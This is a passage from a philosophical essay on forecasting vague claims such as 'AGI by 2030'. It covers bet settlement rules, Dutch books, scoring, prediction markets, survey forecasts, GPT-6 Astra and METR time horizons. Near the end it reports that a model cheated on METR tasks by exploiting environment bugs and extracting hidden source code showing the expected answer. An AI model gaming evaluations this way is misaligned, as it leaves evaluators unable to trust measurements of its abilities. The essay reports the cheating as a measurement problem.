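| Someone gives Vera a sharp definition | Her range becomes 20% or 70% | Nothing changes |
| Better evidence about AI progress arrives | Her range narrows only if a borderline outcome becomes less likely | Her range usually narrows |
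| The systems of 2030 turn out to be borderline for Vera and score 75 on Thea's test | Her credence is 0 or 1, depending on the line | Her credence is 0 |

A reader could narrow Vera's range by asking her what she means by AGI. Asking Thea the same question wouldn't narrow hers, but showing her better data might.

One person can have both problems. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.5 in the borderline scenario, but her evidence about the clear cases is so thin that her credence in clear AGI ranges from 0.1 to 0.3. Her credence in "AGI by 2030" is then 0.1 to 0.3 on a high line, which excludes the borderline scenario, and 0.6 to 0.8 on a low line, which includes it. If she reports only "0.1 to 0.8", she hides the gap between 0.3 and 0.6, and readers can't tell how much the range would narrow if she defined her terms. She would do better to give one range for each definition.

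## Bets and scores when the outcome is a borderline case

A forecaster who reports one range for each definition of "AGI" still has to name a single price if someone offers her a bet. Suppose the bet pays $1 if there is AGI by 2030 and nothing if there isn't. Many philosophers measure a person's credence by the price she thinks fair for such a bet. But the bet's terms don't cover borderline cases, and she can't work out a fair price until she knows what the bet pays in those cases, which is called the settlement rule.

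### The Dutch book argument

Suppose a bet pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and someone would either buy or sell it for 30 cents. Her betting quotient for rain is 0.3, the price divided by the possible payout. On the betting reading of credence, 0.3 is also her credence that it will rain.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the Dutch book argument to Frank Ramsey. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and collects $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both her credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy both bets from her for 80 cents and collect $1. A bookmaker can construct a similar set of bets against anyone whose betting quotients break the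 probability axioms. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose betting quotients obey the axioms.

The threat of losing money is a weak reason to obey the axioms, since people can refuse to bet and may never meet a clever bookmaker. The philosopher Alan Hájek also points out that someone who violates the axioms is open to a guaranteed gain if each bet is reversed. So defenders of the Dutch book argument often treat the loss as a sign of inconsistent beliefs, not as the harm itself. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes that a person is incoherent if and only if she would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved.

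In the example, the loss is certain because exactly one of the two bets pays. If the bets are on "there will be AGI by 2030" instead of "it will rain", the bookmaker might treat both as lost in the borderline scenario, which would cost the person $1.20. Or he might cancel both and return her money, in which case she loses nothing and her loss was never certain.

### Five prices for one bet

In the three-scenario example, the forecaster has credences of 0.2 in a clear case of AGI, 0.5 in a borderline case and 0.3 in a clear non-case. These are her fair prices for a $1 bet on "AGI by 2030" under five settlement rules:

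| What happens in the borderline scenario | Fair price |
|---|---|
| The bet loses | 0.2 |
| The bet wins | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 |
| The bookmaker cancels the bet and returns the price | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 |
| The bet pays the claim's degree of truth, 0.6 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 |
| A judge decides, and has a 0.8 chance of saying yes | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 |

The forecaster's view of the future is the same in every row, yet her fair price ranges from 20 to 70 cents.

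If a borderline outcome cancels the bet and she pays q, she gains 1 − q in the clear case, loses q in the clear non-case and breaks even in the borderline scenario. The bet is fair when 0.2 × (1 − q) = 0.3 × q, which gives q = 0.4, her credence that there will be AGI given that the outcome is clear. This number can be very misleading on its own. Someone with credences of 0.02 in a clear case, 0.97 in a borderline case and 0.01 in a clear non-case would pay about 67 cents, although she thinks there is only a 2% chance of clear AGI.

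The judge's 0.8 doesn't depend on the 0.6. The forecaster may think the borderline systems are only slightly more AGI than not and still expect this judge to be generous. The price of 60 cents also assumes that the judge never gets a clear case wrong.

If two bookmakers took bets on the same claim, one counting a borderline outcome as a win and the other as a loss, the difference between the two prices would give a forecaster's credence that the outcome will be borderline. Suppose she buys the first bet for 70 cents and sells the second for 20 cents. If the claim is clearly true, she collects $1 and pays out $1. If it is clearly false, neither bet pays. If the outcome is borderline, she collects $1 and owes nothing. She has therefore spent 50 cents on a $1 bet that the outcome will be borderline, so her credence that it will be is 0.5.

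### Which prices are safe under which rule

If the bet on "AGI by 2030" loses in the borderline scenario, the bet on "no AGI by 2030" could either win or lose. On most markets the second bet wins, so its fair price is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and the two prices add up to 1. Field's forecaster has credences of only 0.2 and 0.3, which match the fair prices only if both bets lose in the borderline scenario.

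Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014), in *Coherence in the aggregate*, describe a theorem that fits this second contract. They start from Bruno de Finetti's betting game, in which a bookmaker publishes a price for each event and a gambler then chooses how much to stake on each one. A negative stake forces the bookmaker to swap sides with the gambler. The prices are coherent if no choice of stakes guarantees the bookmaker a loss. If every event turns out true or false, the coherent prices are exactly those that fit a probability function.

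In 1989 Jean-Yves Jaffray changed one condition of the betting game, so that a bet on an event pays only if what the players know at settlement logically implies the event. If they know only that the outcome is either AGI or not AGI, a bet on "AGI or no AGI" pays, but a bet on either one alone does not. Jaffray proved that the coherent prices in this game are exactly those that fit a belief function, the kind of function that describes Field's credences.

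If neither bet pays in a borderline case, Field's forecaster therefore avoids the guaranteed loss that worries Dietz. But Jaffray's game concerns players who lack information, so the theorem also applies to people who never find out what happened, and it can't show that a borderline case has no answer.

*A note on the Dutch Book method* (Paris 2001) gives a more general proof, which yields the counterparts of probability functions for several non-classical logics. According to *Probability and nonclassical logic* (Williams 2013), one of Paris's results, which builds on Shafer and Jaffray, applies to supervaluationism. If a claim scores 1 when it is true on every precisification and 0 otherwise, the functions one can get by averaging the scores over the possibilities are, again, exactly the belief functions.

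The rule that the bet wins also has a two-sided version, in which bets on "AGI" and on "no AGI" both win in the borderline scenario. The fair prices are then 0.7 and 0.8. These add up to 1.5, but a person who buys both isn't certain to lose, because she collects $2 in the borderline scenario. Williams discusses a logic that fits this contract. In that logic, some claims are both true and false, and a person who knew everything should be certain of them. In the ordinary version, the bet on "no AGI" loses in the borderline scenario, so the prices are 0.7 and 0.3. These are the forecaster's credences if the line for "AGI" is drawn low. Her credences are 0.2 and 0.8 if it is drawn high.

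### Bets that pay in part

If the bet pays the claim's degree of truth, the fair price is Smith's expected degree of truth. Milne (2009), in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions*, sets out the scheme. If A has the degree of truth v(A), a person who bets on A at a betting quotient of p with a stake of S has a net gain of

(v(A) − p) × S.

When A is wholly true, the bettor gains (1 − p)S, and when it is wholly false, she loses pS, as in an ordinary bet. If A is true to degree 0.6, her result is the same as winning on 60% of the stake and losing on the other 40%. A single bet therefore leads to a certain loss only if its price p is below 0 or above 1, just as in an ordinary bet.

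The prices of bets on compound claims are more surprising. The forecaster's expected degree of truth for "AGI and not AGI" is 0.2, so she would pay 20 cents for a bet on a contradiction. No bookmaker can turn that price into a certain profit, as long as her other prices are also expected degrees of truth. According to Flaminio and colleagues, Daniele Mundici proved a theorem of this kind for Łukasiewicz's logic. If bets pay in proportion to the degree of truth, the coherent prices are exactly those that fit a state, which is that logic's counterpart of a probability function.

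The bet could still pay more for truer claims, but by a different formula. If it paid the square of the degree of truth, it would pay 36 cents in the borderline scenario, and its fair price would be 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.38. Milne objects that this distorts the resulting "probabilities", because someone certain that the systems were AGI to degree 0.6 would have a "probability" of only 0.36. That is a good reason not to treat 0.36 as her credence, but it isn't an objection to the bet, since 36 cents would be the right price for it.

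The proportional bet is equivalent to a bet that pays $1 in the clear case together with a bet that pays 60 cents in the borderline scenario. If both scenarios have sharp boundaries, these are two ordinary bets, worth 20 and 30 cents. Milne similarly remarks that Zadeh's formula is an ordinary average once the degrees of truth are fixed.

### Bets that are called off

Cancelling a bet in the borderline scenario makes it a conditional bet, which goes ahead only if the outcome is clear. In Milne's general scheme for such bets, the net gain is v(B) × (v(A) − p) × S, where B is the condition, here "the outcome is clear". In the borderline scenario v(B) is 0, so nobody gains or loses.

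The person who paid 60 cents for each side avoided a certain loss only because the bookmaker would cancel both bets if the outcome was borderline. The bookmaker can make her loss certain by adding one more bet. Suppose her credence that the outcome will be clear is 0.5, so she accepts 5 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays 10 cents if it is clear. If the outcome is clear, she gains 5 cents on this bet and loses 20 on the other two. If it is borderline, she loses 5 cents. She loses money either way, so under this cancellation rule her prices for "AGI" and "no AGI" should add up to 1 after all. The argument requires that she and the bookmaker agree on whether the outcome is clear, which higher-order vagueness may prevent.

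Someone whose credences add up to less than 1 can use the same ratio to bet safely. For example, Field's forecaster can divide her credences of 0.2 and 0.3 by their sum, 0.5, and bet at prices of 0.4 and 0.6. Wroński and Godziszewski, in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, argue that the classical Dutch book argument fails against a class of people who violate the probability axioms.

Less simple kinds of imprecision are harder to handle. Milne (2008), in *Bets and Boundaries*, considers events that remain imprecise whatever evidence is available, for example because a measuring device has limited accuracy. In an especially simple model, such an event has a lower and an upper probability that can be calculated, much like the forecaster's 0.2 and 0.7. In other models, Milne finds that betting considerations favour one way of drawing the limits, "but nothing works well".

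### Why betting can't choose the theory

Each of these theorems assumes a settlement rule and works out which prices are safe under it, but none shows which rule is correct. Williams uses the term "pragmatic loading" for the amount a bet should pay when the claim has a given truth status, and notes that one could also cancel the bet or deny that any payment is right. A person's credences are safe from Dutch books if and only if they are weighted averages of these amounts. So Field can defend his credences by assuming that both bets lose in a borderline case, and Smith can defend his by assuming that each bet pays in part, but an opponent who rejects the assumption has no reason to be persuaded.

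The theorems also require the fair price of a bet to equal the person's credence in the claim. In ordinary cases, this requirement is hard to separate from the idea of a fair bet, because the bet pays exactly when the claim is true. When borderline outcomes are possible, the forecaster has to work out the price from her credences in all three scenarios and the settlement rule. Suppose she accepts Smith's theory and has a credence of 0.5 in "AGI by 2030". She should pay 20 cents for a bet that loses in the borderline scenario, even though she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

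Bets have a different problem if, as epistemicists believe, "AGI" has a hidden boundary. A natural bet would pay $1 if the systems are above that boundary, and the forecaster's fair price would be 50 cents, but nobody could ever find out whether the bet should pay.

### Accuracy instead of money

Other philosophers defend the probability axioms without mentioning bets. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, argues that obeying the axioms contributes to accuracy. A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between a credence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain scores a total of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, she would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. She could know before learning anything about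 the weather that the second pair would be more accurate.

Williams extends this argument to borderline cases by replacing the 1 or 0 with the credence that a person who knew everything ought to have, which he calls a "cognitive loading". If someone's credences are not weighted averages of these ideal credences, another set of credences is more accurate in every possibility. The argument therefore depends on an ideal credence for the borderline scenario, just as the Dutch book argument depends on a payment.

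The figures below compare Field's pair of credences, 0.2 in "AGI" and 0.3 in "no AGI", with an alternative pair that adds up to 1. The two rows for the borderline scenario use the ideals that suit Field and Smith:

| Outcome | Ideal credences | Score of 0.2 and 0.3 | Score of 0.45 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly AGI | 1 and 0 | 0.73 | 0.605 |
| Clearly not AGI | 0 and 1 | 0.53 | 0.405 |
| Borderline, on Field's view | 0 and 0 | 0.13 | 0.505 |
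| Borderline, on Smith's view | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.045 |

If Smith is right about the ideal, 0.45 and 0.55 are in every scenario more accurate than the pair Field's forecaster gives. If Field is right, her pair is much more accurate in the borderline scenario, and 0.45 and 0.55 don't beat it overall. So someone undecided between the two theories can't use the accuracy argument to choose between them.

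The arguments from money and from accuracy can conflict. Suppose a person knows that "this is AGI" is exactly half true, and accepts Smith's view that she should half-believe "this is AGI and it isn't". By Smith's ideal, her credence of 0.5 in that contradiction is perfectly accurate. But if half-true claims pay nothing, she will pay 50 cents for a bet on it that can never pay out. Williams notes that making the payment equal the ideal credence avoids this. He can imagine some philosophers basing the payment on the ideal credence, others basing the ideal credence on the payment, and others treating both as basic, and he leaves the choice open.

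There may also be no ideal credence in a borderline claim. Tim Maudlin takes this view of paradoxical sentences such as "this sentence is not true", whose status, on his account, gives no guidance about what to believe or assert. If borderline claims are like that, the natural policy is not to score forecasts of them.

### Scoring a forecast of 0.5

Forecasting platforms need a policy for borderline outcomes because they rank forecasters by the Brier score or something similar. Suppose a forecaster reports 0.5 for "AGI by 2030" and the outcome is a borderline case. If the platform records the outcome as 0 or 1, her score is 0.25. If it records 0.6, her score is 0.1² = 0.01, which is nearly perfect. If it doesn't score the question, her forecast doesn't count toward her record.

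Before the outcome, she can work out which report would give her the best score on average. It is the same number as her fair price for a bet under the matching settlement rule:

| How the platform records a borderline outcome | Best report | Average score of the best report | Average score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| As 1 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| As 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
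| Not at all (average over scored outcomes) | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who reports 0.5 on a platform that treats borderline outcomes as 0 will score worse than she could have, even if all her beliefs about future systems are reasonable. Average scores from platforms with different rules are also hard to compare, because her 0.5 gets a score of 0.13 on one platform and 0.25 on another, although her skill is the same.

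Leaving out borderline outcomes also removes a useful test, because forecasters get no credit for correctly expecting the systems to be borderline and no penalty for having been certain that the outcome would be clear.

### Howard's clairvoyant

One way to avoid choosing a settlement rule is to ask a question that can't have a borderline outcome. Ron Howard, who helped found decision analysis, proposed the clairvoyant test to check for this. The clairvoyant is an imaginary person who knows every fact about the past and the future but exercises no judgement. An event is well defined if she could say whether it happens without asking what the question means.

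"AGI by 2030" fails the test. If the borderline scenario is going to happen, the clairvoyant can list every task the systems will do, but she will have to ask how many tasks are enough. "A system will score at least 80 on this benchmark before 1 January 2030, according to the benchmark's official results page" comes much closer to passing. A question can also pass by naming a judge, because the clairvoyant can see how a particular panel will vote even if she has no idea whether the systems are AGI.

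Howard's test needs the restriction on judgement. If Williamson is right that vague words have hidden boundaries, a clairvoyant who knew everything would also know the boundary of "AGI", and every vague question would pass the test. The test is useful only if the clairvoyant has to work from facts that people could record.

Almost no question passes completely. The test's organisers might withdraw a score of 80 after an appeal, or a system might reach that score with some human help. Question writers can deal with the cases they think of, but some future cases will not have occurred to anyone, as with Ngo's friend and the word "extinct".

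### How forecasting platforms settle questions

Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities and receive scores, can annul a question if it turns out to be badly specified. It doesn't score forecasts on annulled questions, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they would give if they knew the question wouldn't be annulled.

On Manifold, where people trade with play money, a question's creator usually settles it and can choose a percentage instead of "yes" or "no". If the creator chooses 60%, a "yes" share pays 60% of its full value and a "no" share pays 40%. This works like a bet on a degree of truth, but the creator may have chosen 60% for another reason, such as doubt about what happened.

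Polymarket, where people trade with cryptocurrency, is closest to the rule with a judge. Someone proposes a result, and others can challenge it. If the dispute continues, holders of a separate crypto token called UMA vote on the result.

In 2025, Polymarket traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He had worn military-style clothes in public since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In late June he attended the NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket and matching trousers. Some news outlets called the outfit a suit, but other observers disagreed. After repeated disputes, the UMA vote settled the market as "no". Trading volume exceeded $200 million, but that counts every trade, so much less was at stake at any one time.

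Traders could all look at photographs of the jacket, and a closer look at the stitching would not have ended their argument. The dispute was much like one over whether a two-thirds-full glass is "pretty full", except that the rules required a "yes" or a "no" and people had money on the answer. Critics also complained that UMA holders could vote on markets in which they had bets.

A trader who had seen the photographs and was certain that the outfit was a suit, but who expected the voters to say "no" with a probability of 0.9, should have sold "yes" shares at any price above 10 cents. A second trader, who thought it plainly wasn't a suit but had the same expectation about the vote, should have done the same. So a price of 10 cents would have meant, roughly, that traders had a credence of 0.1 that the market would settle as "yes". It wouldn't have meant that they had a credence of 0.1 in the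 claim "this is a suit", or that they thought the claim was true to degree 0.1.

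## What forecasts of AGI by a given year are credences in

Most published forecasts of AGI are made without betting money, but readers still need to know what would make them right. Each autumn the investor Nathan Benaich publishes a *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next 12 months. The last of the nine predictions in the October 2026 edition is just "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that it comes with no definition, so it is unclear how Benaich will score it. Of the ten predictions he made in 2025, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. When a prediction had several conditions, he judged it on all of them, not only the easiest, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to judge.

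Other forecasters replace the vague word "AGI" with a checklist of tests, a panel's verdict, or a description of the work AI can do. Their probabilities are then credences in different claims, even when everyone calls the claim "AGI".

### Checklists

The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions of this kind. The weaker one asks when a single system will meet four criteria, which Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* lists. The system must be able to:

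- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize (an award for chatbots);
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
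- learn the Atari game "Montezuma's Revenge" and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

It must also be able to explain its reasoning on, say, an SAT problem, so that nobody can pass by joining four specialised programs.

The stronger question includes a harder Turing test. According to Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the test is adversarial, lasts two hours, and lets people send images and audio as well as text. The system must also have broad expert knowledge, be skilled at programming problems, and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

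In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for the weaker checklist and October 2032 for the stronger one, so forecasters as a group gave each checklist about a 50% chance of being complete by its date.

The weaker question originally used the term "artificial general intelligence". By the time Metaculus (2023) published a copy, the term had changed to "weakly general AI", but the criteria visible in that copy match the old ones. The criteria determine what the forecast is about, so someone who quoted the old forecast as a date for AGI and someone who quotes the new one as a date for weakly general AI are reporting credences in the same claim.

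Fixed criteria also make it easier to see when people change their minds. In August 2025, the median for the stronger question was July 2032, with a 25% chance by November 2027 and a 75% chance by December 2041 (Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, 2020). A copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 shows a median of September 2032. The median moved by only about three months in the year to July 2026, and because the criteria were fixed, a change in the meaning of "AGI" can't have hidden a bigger shift.

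The dates are less informative about AI's general abilities, because a system has to meet every criterion and a single awkward one can delay the date. If a forecaster has a credence of 0.9 that AI will meet each of four criteria by 2030, and treats them as independent, her credence that it will meet all four is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The limit on SAT exams is especially awkward. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten of them, so it could fail this condition however good it is at mathematics. The weaker question also settles only when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers confidently state that it qualifies. If no company cares about an old Atari game, the question could settle years after AI is able to meet the criteria.

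The checklist still uses vague words such as "reliably", "robust" and "comparable", which have borderline cases. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author votes on it with two AI experts he chooses.

A forecaster can also accept that a system meets a checklist and deny that it is AGI. The creator of the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will settle it by whether he feels comfortable using the term "AGI" for the first system that meets the stronger checklist. Traders put the chance that the checklist is too weak at 76%. There were only a handful of them, so the figure is poor evidence about the checklist, but anyone who agrees with them should have a lower credence in "AGI by 2032" than in a system meeting the stronger checklist by 2032.

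### Verdicts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). In April and May 2026, it asked them for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it does. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

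The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. An expert with exactly these figures has a credence of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 that the panel will agree by 2050, so it would be a mistake to quote her forecast as a 50% chance of AGI by then. Her credence reaches 0.5 when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, some time between 2050 and 2065.

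The experts are forecasting both AI systems and other people's judgements of them. An expert who thinks that a system will meet both conditions in 2045, but that her colleagues will take five years to accept it, should answer 2050. If she expects excited colleagues to accept a weaker system in 2042, she should answer 2042, even though she will disagree with them. For distant dates, she also has to guess who will be on the panel.

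The definition leaves the panel much to disagree about, since it is debatable which tasks are "economically useful" and no one has tested every occupation. In a footnote, the institute words the threshold differently, as outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best person in a field is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, so an expert with the footnote in mind would probably name a later year.

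Questions about a panel's future opinions are also easy to misreport. In an online discussion of an earlier survey, a commenter thanked the Forecasting Research Institute for revising its report after an error involving such a question. Suppose a forecaster is almost certain that progress by 2030 will be moderate, but expects 20% of panelists to describe it as "rapid". It would be a mistake to report that she gives rapid progress a 20% chance.

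### Tasks and jobs

The third substitute for "AGI" is a description of the work that machines can do. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

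The researchers' dates are in the wrong order, because they put full automation of occupations 69 years after full automation of tasks. An occupation is a task or a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do the same for every occupation. By the probability axioms, full automation of occupations by any given year must therefore be at least as likely as full automation of tasks by that year.

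Different people answered the two questions, so no single researcher need have been inconsistent. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and two large random groups are very unlikely to have such different views about the future of machines. Vagueness in "task" or "occupation" can't justify the gap either, because the order of the dates is a penumbral connection. Wherever one draws the lines, the date for occupations can be no later than the date for tasks, as long as doing a job counts as doing tasks.

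More likely, the two wordings made people think of different things. AI Impacts first asked the occupations group about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and about a job that respondents expected to be among the last to be automated. People who had just thought about such jobs would naturally give a late date. The group asked about "every task" had no such prompt and may have thought mainly of tasks on which AI was already making progress.

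AI has advanced so much since 2023 that neither date is a good guide to current opinion, but comparing them still helps show how much wording matters. AI Impacts asked the same questions in 2022 and got 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. The date for tasks moved by 13 years between the two surveys, the year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, which is less than a fifth of the difference that wording made in 2023.

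The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, avoids "every" by describing one job. It forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", a system so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is closer to being checkable, though it depends on a choice that companies will probably never have to make. On most definitions, forecasting an automated coder is also not the same as forecasting AGI, since such a system could still be poor at law or medicine.

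### Whether GPT-6 Astra is a borderline case

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a news conference that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. He gave no definition, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said muddies the debate, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026).

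Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI made no formal claim that Astra meets this definition. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, uses a very different definition. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

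By ARC Prize's definition, Astra isn't AGI if people can learn even one skill that it can't. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize has said that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and rule-bound. Marcus (2026) agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and expects the model to have many problems with open-ended work. At the end of 2024, he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on a list of ten tasks. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Marcus thought Astra might manage one or two of them.

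OpenAI's definition is harder to apply because it depends on what counts as "most". Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. Neither figure measures the share of the economy's work that Astra can do, and a model can complete a task without outperforming a person at it. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't report a result on GDPval, its own test of professional work.

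Much of the doubt about whether Astra is AGI is ordinary ignorance, so disagreement alone doesn't make it a borderline case. Marcus says the key unknown is how robust its new abilities are, which further tests could show. Part of the dispute also comes from the ambiguity of "AGI". Someone who uses OpenAI's definition and someone who uses ARC Prize's could agree about every fact and give different answers without contradicting each other.

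The evidence suggests that present systems clearly don't meet the demanding definitions. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published new results on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures rule out "every occupation" or "any skill", but not "most work". I think Astra may well already be a borderline case on that looser reading, because even complete records of what it can do at work wouldn't settle how much work is "most" or how much human supervision "highly autonomous" allows.

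### Whether disagreement shows that AGI is near

The philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers who see it from below can sensibly plan to rope themselves together once inside. But the haze thickens slowly as they climb, and there is no moment when they all agree that they have entered the cloud. Ord thinks the idea of AGI was similarly useful from a distance, and that it is already debatable whether we have reached AGI.

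*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, an online post, argues that if people now disagree about whether AGI exists, we must be close to it. The post compares this to planning a holiday in New York. People who live far away can easily agree to go there, but when they get close, they start to argue about whether they meant the state or the city, and which theatre.

One reader objected that people also disagree about what the second coming of Christ will look like, which doesn't mean that it is about to happen. He thinks of AGI as AI that builds Dyson spheres, structures that surround a star to collect its energy, and said that arguments over the word give him no reason to expect Dyson spheres soon. Another participant replied that a dispute is evidence only about the word's average meaning, and so bears on your own meaning only as far as the two are close.

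That participant also put the argument in the form of Bayes' rule. Let V be the chance of a dispute if there is no AGI, divided by the chance of a dispute if there is. Then

P(AGI given a dispute) = 1 / (1 + V × (1 − P(AGI)) / P(AGI)).

Suppose your credence that AGI already exists is 0.2 before you hear about the dispute. If disputes are ten times as likely when AGI exists as when it doesn't, V is 0.1 and your credence should rise to about 0.71. If they are only twice as likely, V is 0.5 and your credence should rise to 0.33. I doubt V is very small. AI companies gain from announcing AGI early, and critics like to contradict them, so I expect some dispute whether or not AGI exists.

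The formula has a bigger problem, which is that it leaves out borderline cases. People argue most when a system is borderline, and they would probably argue much less about a clear case of AGI. With three possibilities instead of two, and invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

| Present systems are | Credence before | Chance of a dispute | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly AGI | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
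| Borderline | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| Clearly not AGI | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.48 |

To get the last column, multiply the two figures in each row and divide by the sum of these products, 0.44. The dispute doubles the credence that present systems are borderline but lowers the credence that they are clearly AGI. So the argument from New York gives some support to the claim that present systems are borderline. It gives little evidence about when systems will clearly be AGI, since that depends on how wide the borderline region is and how fast systems are improving.

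### Three measurements of one model

Some forecasters hope to avoid these arguments by forecasting a measurement, often METR's time horizon. METR times people on a set of software tasks, and a model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected a model to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028.

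In June 2026, METR (2026) reported its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The length of the horizon depends on how one counts these attempts:

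| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. The three treatments correspond to settling a borderline bet as lost, void or won. Suppose forecasters had been asked whether any model released by July 2026 would have a 50% horizon of at least 40 hours. Based on this model's results, the answer would be "no" by METR's usual method and "yes" by either of the others.

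The three figures differ because "the length of task that a model can complete" doesn't settle how to count attempts that clearly broke the rules. METR could identify such attempts, so borderline cases of cheating aren't the main problem. A model that breaks into the marking system has shown considerable skill, but not the skill that the task was meant to test. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of the model's abilities. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

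A question writer can remove this doubt by naming METR's usual method in advance, but that method may have to change as models improve. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described AI capabilities as getting harder to measure, and METR's updated plot includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. A forecast about "METR's time horizon" in 2030 is therefore partly a forecast of which tasks METR will use by then.

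Even a stable measurement may be a poor guide to the work people care about. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that the models could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

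### Ord's case against crisp definitions

Ord thinks a definition that is easy to check can be a poor guide to what matters. He wants to know when AI will change the world so much that earlier plans stop making sense, for example because AI could take over if it had the wrong goals, or because it has doubled the rate of technological progress. His median date for this is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He uses this forecast to decide which projects will produce results in time.

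A reader objected that Ord's milestones are as vague as "AGI" and could happen years apart. People might argue for a long time about whether AI could take over, just as they argue about whether it is AGI.

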